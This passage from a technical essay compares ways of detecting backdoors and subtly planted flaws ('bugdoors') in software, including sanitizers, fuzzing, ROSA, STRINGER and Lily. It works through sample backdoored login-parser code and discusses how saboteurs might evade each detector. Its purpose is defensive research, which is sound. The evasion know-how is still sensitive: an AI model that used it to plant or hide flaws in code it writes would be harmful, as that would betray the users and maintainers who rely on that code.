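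Compiler optimization can also hide a fault from a sanitizer. Clang adds AddressSanitizer's checks after most optimizations, so it does not check an access that the optimizer has already removed. Clang's developers regard this as intended, because adding the checks earlier would make the tool too slow. A removed write does no harm in that build, but another compiler, or Clang with other settings, may keep it in the program that users run.

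Sanitizers also have bugs of their own. One test program copies a whole struct over a single integer, a gross error that causes a stack overflow. From version 9 on, the compiler GCC failed to report the overflow when it compiled the program without optimization, although it did report it at other settings. Clang reported it at every setting. Testing with more than one compiler reduces the risk that such a bug hides a flaw.

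### Errors that break no memory rule

Aitel's description of a bugdoor includes code that gets authentication slightly wrong, which it can do without touching forbidden memory. In the altered Linux kernel line from 2003, for example, the assignment is legal C, so none of the three sanitizers would report it.

The login parser can have a flaw of this kind too. Suppose its author starts from the correct version and changes only the line that sets the flag:

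```c
    if (len > 0) l->must_auth = 1;
```

An empty name now leaves the byte as it was. A fuzzer will produce an empty name within seconds, but whether a sanitizer reports anything depends on how the server allocated the struct. If it used `malloc`, the byte has no defined value, and MemorySanitizer reports the fault when the server decides whether to ask for a password. The harness has to include that decision, because the parser alone never reads the byte. If the server used `calloc`, which fills new memory with zeros, the byte is a valid 0, so the client gets in without a password and MemorySanitizer reports nothing. Clearing memory is a common precaution, but here it prevents the only sanitizer that could have found the flaw from detecting it.

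Arithmetic can also hide a backdoor. When an unsigned number in C exceeds its maximum, it wraps round to zero. The standard defines this, so UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer leaves the check for it out of its default group. The same goes for conversions that cut off the upper part of a number. A tester can switch these checks on, and LLVM says the behaviour they report is often unintentional. But it also says common programming patterns trigger them so often that the results may be too noisy for some projects, and it provides options to ignore those patterns. In a project like that, a planted wraparound in a length calculation would be one of many reports.

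### The same mistake in Python, JavaScript, Go and Rust

Many languages check array indexes in the finished program, not just in test builds. In those languages, an off-by-one write like Version B's has a different effect.

In Rust, a write to element 32 of a 32-element array makes the program panic, which by default ends the current thread. Go also panics, and Python raises an exception. A fuzzer for these languages can treat a panic or an uncaught exception as a finding, so it doesn't need a sanitizer to detect this class of fault. The bounds check also prevents the write, so the attacker's payload fails and the 32-character name can at most interrupt the service. However, Rust code in blocks marked `unsafe` can skip the check, and Python programs often call libraries written in C, so out-of-bounds writes can still corrupt memory there.

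The exception helps only if the rest of the program handles it properly. Suppose a Python server wraps its login code in a handler that catches every error, logs it and continues the session. An index error inside the password check would then let the client through, and the fuzzer would report nothing because the exception never leaves the handler.

JavaScript is more permissive and returns `undefined` when a program reads past the end of an array. In a condition, `undefined` counts as false. If a server keeps its "ask for a password" flags in an array and reads one position too far, it doesn't ask for a password and throws no exception.

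Even Go, which checks every index, permits a close copy of Version B. A Go *slice* is a view of part of an array, and the built-in function `append` writes into the same array as long as there is room behind the slice:

```go
buf := make([]byte, 33)                 // 32 bytes for the name, then the flag
buf[32] = 1                             // 1 = ask for a password
name := append(buf[:0], msg[1:1+n]...)  // copies n bytes of the name
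name = append(name, 0)                  // if n is 32, this clears the flag
```

Every operation here is legal Go. With a name of 32 bytes, the second `append` writes a zero to the one free byte after the name. Nothing panics, because the array has 33 elements. A reviewer might find the code odd, since a Go programmer would have little reason to end a name with a zero byte, but the need to exchange data with software written in C could serve as an excuse.

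Memory-safe languages prevent overflows between separate objects, so the author of a bugdoor is more likely to use a logic error, which sanitizers have no rules to detect.

### Tests with bugs that researchers inserted

Researchers who evaluate fuzzers often insert bugs into programs so that they know how many there are to find. These tests are the closest thing to an experiment on bugdoors, but the inserted bugs differ from bugdoors in ways that affect the results.

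REDQUEEN's near-perfect score on LAVA-M is an example. A typical LAVA bug compares four bytes of input with a fixed value and, on a match, pushes a pointer far out of bounds. The bug has the explicit trigger of Version A, followed by a memory fault that usually crashes the program. Finding nearly all such bugs is strong evidence that a fuzzer can get past comparisons, but it doesn't show whether the fuzzer can find flaws like Version B, where the comparison is easy to pass and the fault is hard to notice.

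Magma is more realistic because its developers took bugs that maintainers had fixed in real libraries and put them back into newer versions. They also added markers that record when a run reaches a bug and when it meets the conditions for the fault, whether or not the program crashes. An evaluation can thus distinguish a fuzzer that never triggered a bug from one that triggered it without detecting it. A later tool, FixReverter, finds and undoes checks that resemble known bug fixes, much as Version B's author did with the length check.

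Bugs taken from past fixes are still a biased sample, because somebody had to find them first, and many were found through a crash or a sanitizer report. A flaw that no tool can report enters such a collection only if a person noticed it by reading the code or seeing its effects. Detection rates on re-inserted bugs will therefore tend to overstate how well the same tools would do against a saboteur.

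To enlarge their benchmark, Kokkonis and colleagues asked a researcher who had not worked on their tool to plant backdoors in Magma's programs by hand, because no software existed that could insert non-trivial backdoors automatically. The researcher chose explicit triggers, such as secret values in image metadata and a secret keyword in a database query. All 17 backdoors in the finished benchmark, including the seven real ones, depend on a special value or command, and none is a bugdoor.

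### Which planted flaws the standard tools catch

In the same paper, Kokkonis and colleagues write that bugdoors "can be detected using well-established tools and practices for software hardening". They say this in their review of related work to explain why they concentrate on other backdoors, and their experiments do not test it.

The claim holds well for overflows like Thomas and Francillon's example, in which a username and password are copied unchecked into a block of memory. Any long enough password overruns the block, so a fuzzer soon produces one. AddressSanitizer reports the overflow because the first byte past the end of the block lies in a redzone. A saboteur who planted this flaw in a project with a decent fuzzing harness could expect it to be found within days.

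The claim is half true for the FFmpeg flaw. AddressSanitizer is designed to report such out-of-bounds writes, but the fuzzers did not produce a frame with enough slices to cause one.

A team that runs only AddressSanitizer will miss Version B. A team that also uses the `bounds` check and makes the program stop after a report will catch it, unless the write is in a helper function. Flaws in login logic, such as the conditional line that skips an empty name, will usually pass all three sanitizers. To detect them, somebody has to write down what the program should do, for example as an assertion that `must_auth` is 1 whenever the parser returns successfully.

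The sanitizers and the leading fuzzers are free, so a saboteur can also run them before submitting a flawed change and discard every version that produces a report. Accidental bugs go through no such selection. The claim is therefore most likely to hold for careless attackers and for projects that test with private harnesses or other methods that an outsider cannot easily reproduce.

Some of these checks can remain in the released program. LLVM advises against shipping the full UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer runtime because it could weaken the program's security. For security-sensitive applications, it recommends trap mode or a minimal runtime instead. If the server shipped with the `bounds` check in trap mode, Version B as written would stop just before the stray write when given a 32-character name. The attacker could still crash the server but could not log in.

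A harmful change may also contain no fault of its own. Aitel mentions a paper by University of Minnesota researchers, whose submissions to the Linux kernel got the university banned from contributing, and observes that such changes often make an existing bug easier to reach. AddressSanitizer can report the resulting fault, but its report shows the old line that made the bad access and the chain of function calls that led there. The new change may be one call in that chain, or may not appear at all if it removed a check that used to reject the input.

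## Recognising an explicit trigger by comparing similar inputs

A *metamorphic oracle* compares runs of one program on related inputs. The tester chooses a relation that should hold between the results, and the oracle reports any inputs whose results violate it. For example, adding an attribute to an XML element should raise the program's attribute count for that element by one. The tester can check this without knowing the right count for either document. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes such relations as partial specifications.

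The relation that Kokkonis and colleagues use applies to almost any program. They define an *input family* as a set of inputs that a program is supposed to treat alike, and expect members of one family to have similar effects outside the program. In their altered copy of sudo, if the user and the command stay the same, correct passwords form one family and incorrect passwords form another. An incorrect password should produce an error message, but the incorrect password "let_me_in" makes sudo run the command.

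Their tool, ROSA, observes these effects through *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system to read a file, send data or start another program. For each run, it records the kinds of call that occurred as the run's *system-call profile*. After "let_me_in", the profile includes the calls that start a new process, which are absent after any other incorrect password.

### Finding a comparable input

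A tester could define the two password families by hand, but sudo also takes user names, commands and many flags, and every combination may be its own family. ROSA therefore estimates which inputs belong to the same family based on the code the program runs for each one.

In phase 1, which lasts one minute in the main experiments, ROSA fuzzes the program and saves the inputs that reach new combinations of edges. These inputs represent normal behaviour, on the assumption that the fuzzer is unlikely to trigger a backdoor so soon.

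In phase 2, ROSA fuzzes the program for hours and compares each new input with the representative whose coverage is most similar. It measures similarity by *Hamming distance*, the number of positions at which two lists differ. Let e(x) be a list of ones and zeros that records which edges the input x took, s(x) a similar list for kinds of system call, and H the Hamming distance. ROSA then applies this rule:

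```
choose the representative r with the smallest H(e(x), e(r))
report x if H(s(x), s(r)) > 0
```

Kokkonis and colleagues illustrate it with a program that has four edges and three kinds of system call:

| Input | Edge 1 | Edge 2 | Edge 3 | Edge 4 | Edge distance from new input | `read` | `kill` | `open` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Representative A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
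| Representative B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | not compared | not compared | not compared |

Representative A is closer, so ROSA compares the new input's profile with A's. The new input used `read` and Representative A did not, so ROSA reports the new input. If both representatives had been equally close, ROSA would have reported the new input only if its profile differed from both of theirs.

A fuzzer tends to hit the same backdoor repeatedly, so ROSA drops a report if an earlier one involved the same representative and the same difference in system calls. This cut the number of reports by a factor of about ten on average, without making ROSA miss any of the backdoors.

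A person has to check each remaining report, which takes about two minutes. The reviewer runs both inputs under strace, a Linux tool that logs system calls, and looks only at the kinds of call that differ between them. For the real backdoor in ProFTPD, the log showed the file server creating a process, switching to user number 0 (root) and starting a command shell. The triggering input was 14 lines long and contained the odd command `HELP ACIDBITCHEZ`.

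If phase 1 is too short, ROSA misses some legitimate behaviour and later reports it as suspicious. If it is too long, the fuzzer may trigger the backdoor and ROSA will record the result as normal, which Kokkonis and colleagues call *contamination*. They tried durations from 30 seconds to 20 minutes and found all of them acceptable, with 72 per cent of runs succeeding in the worst case. They chose one minute using the same benchmark on which they then reported their results, so those results may slightly overstate how well ROSA works.

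Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) are more cautious in *Not In My Git Yard*, writing that the duration needs careful calibration for each program, fuzzer configuration and computer. This calibration is difficult in a real audit, because an auditor who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor can't measure how often a given setting misses one.

### Results on 17 backdoors

To test ROSA, its developers assembled a benchmark called ROSARUM. They followed up 15 reports of real backdoors, but could no longer obtain samples for four and had to adapt several others to run on an ordinary Linux computer. The finished benchmark has seven real backdoors and ten synthetic ones. Four of the real ones come from Belkin, D-Link, Linksys and Tenda routers, and the other three from PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. The synthetic ones are the altered sudo and the nine backdoors in Magma's programs. ROSA's developers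 did not know how those nine worked when they ran their tests on them.

As in Magma, markers show when an input meets the trigger, so the developers could tell whether the fuzzer or the oracle had failed.

The evaluation consisted of 180 eight-hour runs of ROSA, ten on each backdoor and another ten on Belkin's with different seeds. ROSA used AFL++ with its techniques for solving comparisons switched on. It fuzzed the compiled programs in an emulator, which is slower than fuzzing a build from source but works on router firmware whose source code is secret.

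ROSA found the backdoor in 156 of the 180 runs, and in every run for 11 of the 17 backdoors. Detection took about an hour and a half on average, ranging from a minute and a half for Linksys to five hours for libsndfile, a sound library. ROSA never found Belkin's backdoor with the first set of seeds, so the average includes that backdoor only with the second set.

A reviewer had to check about seven inputs per run, roughly a quarter of an hour's work. For successful runs, this figure is how many reports the reviewer would have to pick at random to have a 95 per cent chance of including one that opens the backdoor. The database SQLite needed the most checking, at 26 inputs on average. Without the oracle, a reviewer would have had to check every seed the fuzzer saved, about 12,000 for the XML library libxml2.

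In all 24 failed runs, the fuzzer never triggered the backdoor. Whenever it did trigger a backdoor, the oracle recognised it. Triggering was therefore the harder part in this benchmark, as Wysopal and Eng had expected. However, the fuzzer could find most of the backdoors they considered impossible to find by running the program.

Belkin's backdoor accounts for 13 of the failures. The router's web server opens a web shell, a page for running commands, when a request contains a secret URL. With AFL++'s standard seeds for web servers, all ten runs failed. Kokkonis and colleagues then used bare requests containing little more than a URL, which directed the mutations to the part of the input where the secret belonged, and seven of ten runs succeeded. URLs are a natural place to hide a secret, so an auditor might try the same seeds on any web server. But Kokkonis and colleagues already knew where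 the trigger was, and an auditor who doesn't may have to try many sets of seeds.

### STRINGER and three other tools

Earlier tools mostly looked for backdoors in a program's code rather than in its effects. Thomas, Chothia and Garcia (2017), in *Stringer*, describe one that never runs the program. STRINGER looks for places where a compiled program compares data with a fixed text, then ranks the texts by how much code depends on a match. For each block of instructions *b*, it adds the following amount to the score of a text *s*:

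```
w(b) * ln(1 + p / d)
```

Here w(b) is the number of instructions in block *b*, *p* is the share of known sequences of successful comparisons leading to *b* that include a match with *s*, and *d* is the number of edges entering *b*. A password that is the only way into a large administrative function therefore gets a high score. In a Ray Sharp video recorder, the hard-coded password "664225" scored 30.23 and the username "root" scored 2.77.

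Thomas and colleagues ran STRINGER on about 2.45 million programs from 7,590 firmware images, averaging 1.3 seconds per program. They presented three sets of hard-coded credentials as backdoors. Kokkonis and colleagues later judged one of the three harmless. Thomas and colleagues could not calculate a false-alarm rate because too few suitable backdoors were publicly available.

On ROSARUM, STRINGER identified part of the trigger for four of the 17 backdoors, and a reviewer had to inspect an average of 308 strings per program. Checking a string also takes longer than checking one of ROSA's inputs, because the reviewer has to find the string in the compiled code and work out what it does. But those four backdoors, in PHP, ProFTPD, libpng and libsndfile, are all among the six that ROSA missed in at least one run. STRINGER found the one in ProFTPD in seven seconds, while ROSA missed it in four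 of ten runs. An auditor therefore loses little by running STRINGER first, especially on programs with few strings to check, such as libpng, which has nine.

STRINGER would probably overlook Version A. The secret guards a single assignment, so only a few instructions count towards w(b), each worth ln 2, or about 0.7. Compilers also often turn a four-byte `memcmp` into one numerical comparison, leaving no function call for STRINGER to find. Version B contains no fixed text.

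Kokkonis and colleagues could not get the three other tools they considered, Weasel, Firmalice and HumIDIFy, to work on a modern system, so there are no comparable results for these tools. Weasel sends a server inputs built from the server's protocol specification and uses the resulting traces to locate the code that handles commands or grants access. An analyst then has to disassemble that code and look for anything suspicious.

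Firmalice needs an analyst to mark an operation that only a logged-in user should reach. It then uses *symbolic execution*, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that lead the program to the marked point. According to Thomas and colleagues, this took between 12 and 705 minutes on its developers' examples. In principle, Firmalice could expose both versions of the login parser, because each version accepts some message that opens a session without a password. For Version B, Firmalice's model of memory would have to be accurate to the byte.

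HumIDIFy uses machine learning to identify which common protocol a program implements, then checks the program against a profile written by experts. The profile for a web server might rule out UDP, a network protocol that such servers do not normally need. HumIDIFy can detect a hidden service this way, but not a hard-coded password, because that fits the profile.

### ROSA and the login server

No published test has measured how well ROSA detects bugdoors, because ROSARUM contains only backdoors with explicit triggers. We can only infer from ROSA's design how it would treat the two versions of the login parser.

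`parse_login` makes no system calls, so if the harness calls only this function, every input has the same profile and ROSA reports neither version. ROSA found backdoors planted in libraries such as libpng, but the one in libpng runs a command as soon as an input triggers it. In the login parser, the effect comes later, when the server reads `must_auth`, so the tester has to fuzz the whole server.

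Suppose the server responds to a login message by asking for a password, and switches to the user's account only when it opens a session. In Version A, a name that begins with the secret bytes adds the system call for switching accounts to the profile. If the nearest representative is an ordinary login message, it lacks that call, and ROSA reports the input. In the real D-Link backdoor, a secret value in a web request similarly bypasses authentication. ROSA found it in all ten runs, after 15 minutes on average.

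A 32-character name in Version B has the same effect on the server, so ROSA may report it too. The oracle compares only what the server does afterwards, so it doesn't matter whether an explicit comparison or a stray write cleared the byte. Fuzzing the whole server also makes the fuzzer more likely to keep this input, because the server goes on to run its session code.

ROSA could still miss either version if the seeds include a correct password, because phase 1 would then record a legitimate session as normal. A session opened through the backdoor runs much the same code, apart from the password check, so the legitimate session may be its nearest representative and have the same profile. The tester can avoid this by leaving valid credentials out of the seeds, but the fuzzer will then test little of the code that runs after a login.

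Inputs that trigger the flaw can also contaminate phase 1, particularly if the flaw is easy to trigger. With a 40-byte seed and 1,000 runs a second, random changes would set the length to 32 about six times during that phase. ROSA could then store a 32-character name as an example of normal behaviour and fail to flag later ones. The same could happen with Version A if the fuzzer copies the secret from the comparison within the first minute.

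A whole server in an emulator would probably run more slowly, which makes early contamination less likely. In the ROSARUM tests, the fuzzer triggered the backdoor during phase 1 in 5.56 per cent of runs. ROSA still found the backdoor in each of those runs, because at least some later inputs that triggered it did not match a contaminated representative. The rate may be higher for bugdoors, because a name of a certain length is easier to hit by chance than the secrets in ROSARUM.

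### False alarms and unchanged profiles

ROSA also reports legitimate features that phase 1 did not reach. In the ten failed Belkin runs with standard seeds, the fuzzer never triggered the backdoor, so every report was a false alarm. A reviewer had to check between two and six inputs per eight-hour run. An auditor of a clean program might face a similar number, though these figures come from only one web server.

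More recent figures come from the evaluation of Lily, the same group's tool for comparing program versions. Kokkonis and colleagues tested an alarm that responded to any unusual profile in the new version, even if the old version behaved the same way. On harmless changes, it gave false alarms in 14 per cent of ten-minute runs for individual commits and 20 per cent for whole releases. A security team can tolerate that rate in a one-off audit, but it would be a nuisance in a check that runs automatically on every change.

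A backdoor can also do harm without changing the profile. ROSA records which kinds of system call occur, but not their order, their number or the data passed to them. A web server normally opens files and sends their contents, so a secret request that makes it send a private file instead of a public one can produce the same kinds of call. Recording file names and other data would reveal the difference, but these also vary between legitimate requests, so recording them would cause many more false alarms.

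Kokkonis and colleagues correctly argue that a backdoor has to use system calls to do anything outside the program, but this doesn't mean that the set of calls must change. They report that several ROSARUM backdoors use only calls that are just as common with harmless inputs, and that ROSA still found them. In their 2026 paper, they accept that an attacker could in theory always reproduce a normal profile, but consider it difficult in practice. The difficulty probably depends on the program. If the login server also opens sessions for guests without a password, it may make the same kinds of call for them as for an administrator.

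### Relations written by language models

A relation written for a particular program can detect effects that system calls do not reveal. For the login parser, any two accepted messages should leave `must_auth` with the same value. A harness could parse the fuzzer's message into one new struct and a fixed message from "alice" into another, then stop if the two flags differ. It would detect both versions as soon as the fuzzer hit the trigger, including the variant of Version B that hides the write in a helper function. The tester would not need to know which value is correct.

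Most harnesses contain no such check. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) inspected 1,068 harnesses from 127 OSS-Fuzz projects. They found that 63.9 per cent relied entirely on crashes, and only 18.9 per cent tested whether the library worked correctly.

They then tried using language models to add the missing checks. Their system, MetaFOE, gives a model information such as a library's documentation and source code, and prompts it to propose relations that should hold. Two researchers check each proposal by hand, and the model writes the accepted relations into an existing harness. If the result does not compile, the model receives the error messages and tries again. MetaFOE then fuzzes each harness for five minutes and discards any that crashes in more than 0.01 per cent of runs or reaches less than a tenth of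 the original harness's coverage.

GLM-4-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1 produced 3,475 relations for ten libraries, and the researchers judged 77.3 per cent of them applicable. About half of the 12,351 harnesses passed the tests. Nearly all of those that compiled but failed did so because they crashed too often. Qian and colleagues suggest that newer and more capable models may do better.

In three-hour fuzzing runs, the accepted harnesses produced 1,528 distinct crashes (1,466 failed assertions and 62 memory errors), compared with two for the original harnesses. Qian and colleagues did not confirm that all 1,528 crashes were bugs, and at least one was not. For Libyaml, which reads the text format YAML, a model had proposed that adding spaces and blank lines to the end of a document should not change its meaning. The resulting harness crashed 141 times, always at the same assertion. The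 proposed relation was wrong because trailing whitespace is part of the content in some YAML text blocks. ChatGPT revised the harness to exclude the case it had been shown, but the new version still produced false alarms.

Qian and colleagues did not test MetaFOE on backdoors, and parts of its design could make them harder to find. The limit of 0.01 per cent is one crash in 10,000 runs, and random changes to a 40-byte seed trigger Version B about that often. MetaFOE might discard the harness that detects the flaw because it crashes too often. A model that reads the source code may also mistake a backdoor for a feature. For Version A, it could propose the rule that the server asks every client for a password except those whose names begin with the four secret bytes.

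## Comparing versions and implementations

A tester can often avoid the work of writing a relation for each program by using a differential test, which takes a second program as the standard. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes the method, based on McKeeman's experience with C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. He fed generated C programs to several compilers, and a person had to look only at the few cases in which the compilers disagreed, crashed or ran forever.

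Differential testing can compare a program with an earlier version of itself or with an independent implementation of the same specification. Gulzar, Zhu and Han describe the first form at Google in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, where engineers run two versions on the same input. Donaldson gives Csmith as an example of the second. It generates random C programs, checks compilers against one another, and has found hundreds of bugs in GCC and LLVM.

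### The login parser against its old version

Suppose the correct login parser is the old version, and a contributor submits Version A or Version B as the new one. The harness passes every message to both parsers and compares their return values. If both accept the message, it also compares the two `must_auth` bytes.

Version A differs from the old parser only on names that begin with the four secret bytes. Both parsers accept such a name, but the old one leaves `must_auth` at 1 and Version A sets it to 0. Version B differs only on names of exactly 32 characters, which the old parser rejects and Version B accepts.

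How soon testing reaches these inputs depends on how the tester chooses what to try. A random 40-byte message exposes Version B whenever its first byte is 32, which happens once in 256 times on average. To expose Version A, the first byte has to be between 4 and 31 and the next four bytes have to match the secret. Boundary-value tests try lengths at and next to the permitted limit, so they include 32, but they don't specify what the name contains.

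| Test | Chance of exposing Version A | Chance of exposing Version B |
|---|---|---|
| One random 40-byte message | 1 in 39 billion | 1 in 256 |
| 1,000 random 40-byte messages | 1 in 39 million | 98 per cent |
| Names made of the letter "a", with lengths 30, 31, 32 and 33 | none | certain |

At 1,000 runs a second, random messages would expose Version B about four times a second and Version A about once every 15 months. A fuzzer that copies values from comparisons closes most of this gap. But no search is guaranteed to find a difference in every pair of programs. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) notes that the general problem is undecidable.

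Like the metamorphic check on `must_auth`, the comparison also exposes the variant of Version B that hides the stray write in a helper function.

### Deciding whether a difference was intended

A new version is supposed to behave differently in some ways. The contributor of Version B might describe the change as "allow names that fill the whole field". A harness that compares only return values will show that the old parser rejects a 32-character name and the new one accepts it, as the contributor announced. The tester also has to see `must_auth` to notice that the longer name removes the password check. That harness would never report Version A, because both parsers return 0.

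McKeeman warned that two programs can give different results and both be right. The C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, so a disagreement between two compilers may not expose a bug, and a tester has to examine each one. Barr, Harman and colleagues note in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that without an automated oracle, a person has to determine whether the observed behaviour is correct. McKeeman also found that developers resisted reports from generated tests, saying things like "Nobody would do that". A busy maintainer could easily dismiss a report about a username that begins with four unprintable bytes for the same reason.

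Independent implementations disagree even more often. The login parser ignores any bytes after the name. Another programmer's parser might reject a message with leftover bytes, and both would be correct if the specification doesn't mention them. The two programs would then disagree on one in eight random 40-byte messages, and a message that exposes Version B would look like another of these harmless disagreements. The tester would have to decide how both programs should handle leftover bytes before the comparison would be useful.

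Some specifications are too loose for this form of comparison. Donaldson describes languages for graphics processors in which the precision of arithmetic is deliberately left open, so a program has no single correct image. He and his colleagues therefore tested each compiler separately, comparing its output on different programs that should produce the same image.

### How Lily filters the differences

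Kokkonis and colleagues built Lily to separate suspicious differences from ordinary ones automatically. Like ROSA, it compares system-call profiles. Developers can run it on each *commit* (a recorded change to the source code), and Linux distribution maintainers can run it on a new release of a program before including it.

Lily keeps the seeds that the fuzzer saved while testing earlier versions. It first runs all of them on the new version and records the resulting profiles as standard. Then it fuzzes the new version for ten minutes, a common limit for fuzzing a commit because developers are waiting for the result. Each time the fuzzer saves a new input, Lily checks that input's profile. If N is the set of standard profiles, and s_old(x) and s_new(x) are the profiles of input x in the two versions, the rule is:

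```
report x if s_new(x) is not in N
        and s_old(x) is not equal to s_new(x)
```

Lily therefore reports a profile only if it is atypical of the new version and absent when the old version runs the same input. Suppose a new release starts writing every request to a log file. Almost every input then has a profile that it didn't have in the old version. But the saved seeds also cause these writes when Lily runs them on the new version, so the profiles are in N and Lily doesn't report them. The comparison with the old version prevents false alarms about rare behaviour that the program has always had but the saved seeds don't trigger.

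For each reported input, Lily lists the changed lines that the input executed. It also uses a debugger to trace the suspicious system calls back to the lines that led to them. The report gives the input and the lines that appear in both lists, or both lists in full if they have no lines in common.

In the real attack on vsFTPd, a username containing ":)" opened a command shell to anyone on the network. The infected release differed from the previous one in 1,407 lines across five files. Lily's report contained seven lines in one file, enough for a reviewer to see that the new code connects a shell to a network socket.

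### Results on 545 changes

Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on the 13 ROSARUM programs whose source code is public. They collected 432 harmless commits and 50 harmless releases, then made 13 commits and 50 releases that contained the benchmark's backdoors. They ran Lily 20 times on each of the 545 changes, for ten minutes per run.

Lily detected the backdoor in 233 of 260 commit runs (90 per cent) and 828 of 1,000 release runs (83 per cent). It found each of the 63 planted backdoors in at least one of 20 runs, but a project would normally run it only once per change. Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that Lily could have prevented the real attacks on PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. This is convincing for vsFTPd, whose backdoor Lily found every time. It found the ProFTPD backdoor in only 34 of 80 release runs, so a single run would have been more likely to miss it than find it. Kokkonis and colleagues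 attribute the low rate to the early, immature harnesses available for the older releases.

On harmless changes, Lily raised a false alarm in 17 of 8,640 commit runs and 43 of 1,000 release runs. To find out whether it needs both parts of its rule, Kokkonis and colleagues also tried each part alone:

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms, commits | False alarms, releases |
|---|---|---|
| Profile is atypical of the new version | 14% | 20% |
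| Profile is absent from the old version | 10% | 58% |
| Both (Lily) | 0.2% | 4.3% |

Comparing against the old version works poorly for releases, which may contain years of intended changes. The simpler rules were not run on the backdoored changes, so the table doesn't show how many extra backdoors the stricter rule misses in exchange for its precision.

Of the 43 false alarms on releases, 40 came from two releases of the sound library libsndfile. Lily flagged both in all 20 runs, so rerunning the test would not have cleared them. Most of the false alarms on commits came from four large merges in PHP, each combining many scattered changes. Maintainers could learn to expect alarms on large merges, but these are also convenient places to hide a backdoor.

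Lily's reports were short for every program. The PHP releases differed by more than two million lines on average, but the reports on them averaged 11 lines. Reports on libtiff, an image library, averaged one line. Kokkonis and colleagues checked the reports by hand and found that each pointed to code that revealed the backdoor.

These results apply to backdoors in code that the harness can reach. Across 337 commits that changed code, fuzzing covered only about 32 per cent of the changed code on average. Some commits were covered completely and others hardly at all, mainly because the harnesses of the time did not call the changed code. With modern harnesses, coverage was typically almost complete.

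### Evading Lily

Kokkonis and colleagues consider several ways an attacker might get past Lily. A maintainer with the right permissions could skip the check. An attacker could put the backdoor in code the fuzzer rarely reaches, spread it over several commits, or make it imitate the system calls of normal runs. Kokkonis and colleagues suggest that the platform hosting the code run Lily as a service outside the project's control, so that maintainers can't skip the check. Code that is hard to fuzz also appears as a gap in the coverage report, which may be why the attackers behind the xz backdoor switched off fuzzing for that project.

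The attackers who targeted PHP used several commits to add the backdoor, remove it and then restore it. When Kokkonis and colleagues replayed this sequence, Lily detected the addition and the restoration, each in 80 per cent of runs, and raised no alarm at the removal.

An attacker could also tamper with the saved seeds, so that Lily records the backdoor's effects as standard. To measure the effect of this, Kokkonis and colleagues added 100 backdoor-triggering inputs to the seeds for each test. Detection fell to 54 per cent for commits and 46 per cent for releases. Some detection remained partly because some backdoors can produce many different profiles, and the added inputs did not cover them all.

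A hardened mode, LilySelective, discards every saved seed whose profile differs between the old and new versions. It removed all the tampered inputs and brought detection back to 90 and 84 per cent. But it discards seeds that show legitimate new behaviour too, so false alarms rose to 215 of 8,640 commit runs and 182 of 1,000 release runs. Kokkonis and colleagues recommend using it on a random sample of changes, which an attacker could not predict.

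### Lily and the 32-character name

All 13 test backdoors have explicit triggers, so Lily's behaviour on bugdoors, like ROSA's, is a matter of inference from its design.

Version A resembles the test backdoors. Suppose again that the server switches accounts when it opens a session, and that no saved seed contains a correct password. A name with the secret bytes runs a line that no other input reaches, so the fuzzer saves the message and Lily checks it. The new version opens a session, which is atypical, while the old version prompts for a password, so Lily reports the message and the added lines.

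Version B can be missed at an earlier stage, because Lily checks only inputs that the fuzzer saves. The vsFTPd backdoor had its own code, so triggering it executed new edges, but a 32-character name executes no new edges in the parser. The fuzzer will save that input only if the session that follows runs code that no earlier input reached. If the seeds include a valid login, the fuzzer may well trigger the flaw, record no new coverage and discard the input.

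Careful testing in the past can also make Lily more likely to miss the flaw. A good test collection for this parser would contain a 32-character name, because that is the shortest name the parser should reject. If a message with that name is among the saved seeds, Lily's ordinary mode runs it on Version B at the start, the server opens a session, and Lily records the session as standard behaviour, even though it is the best available evidence of the flaw. LilySelective would discard the message because its profile changed between the versions.

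### Comparing results as well as system calls

A tool that compared the two versions' results would report that 32-character name immediately. It would also work where the system-call profiles match, as in a harness that calls only `parse_login` or on a server whose guest and administrator sessions make the same kinds of call, because the `must_auth` byte, the reply to the client or the recorded level of access would still differ.

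Accidental errors of this type are common. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) describe a program that calculated with the wrong point because it used the array element `y[i]` where it needed `y[j]`. Both elements exist, so AddressSanitizer would not have reported the error. The program failed 1,297 of a million random tests because of it, and Knight and Leveson detected the failures by comparing the program's results with those of a reference program.

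Kokkonis and colleagues mention earlier research on regression testing that compares outputs, return values or internal states between versions. They suggest adapting it to steer Lily's fuzzer towards inputs that change the system calls. For bugdoors, reporting the changed results themselves would be more useful.

The drawback is that many differences are intended. Comparing only the kinds of system call with those of the old version produced false alarms in 58 per cent of release runs. Comparing full outputs would probably produce more, because they contain much more detail, including dates and random session numbers. A tester can limit the comparison to decisions about access, such as whether a client needs a password or which files it may read. Few legitimate changes affect these decisions, so each difference is worth checking. But somebody who knows the program has to identify the decisions,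 whereas Lily works on any program that has a harness.

### When both programs have the same fault

If both programs are wrong in the same way, comparing them finds nothing. McKeeman observed that an automatic check for unchanged results is useless unless the earlier result is known to be correct. If Version B's length check has been in the parser for five years, any two releases from that period will give the same result for the 32-character name. Likewise, comparing two releases made after 2010 could not have exposed the FFmpeg flaw. Kokkonis and colleagues recommend auditing a program with ROSA before relying on Lily to check later changes.

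An independent implementation doesn't inherit old flaws, but its author may make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested how often this happens. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system without discussing it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and all 27 then ran on the same million random inputs.

If the programs failed independently, their individual failure rates would determine how often two or more fail together. With p_i as the failure rate of program i:

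```
P0    = (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2) ... (1 - p_27)              no program fails
P1    = P0 * [p_1/(1 - p_1) + ... + p_27/(1 - p_27)]   exactly one fails
Pmore = 1 - P0 - P1                                    two or more fail
```

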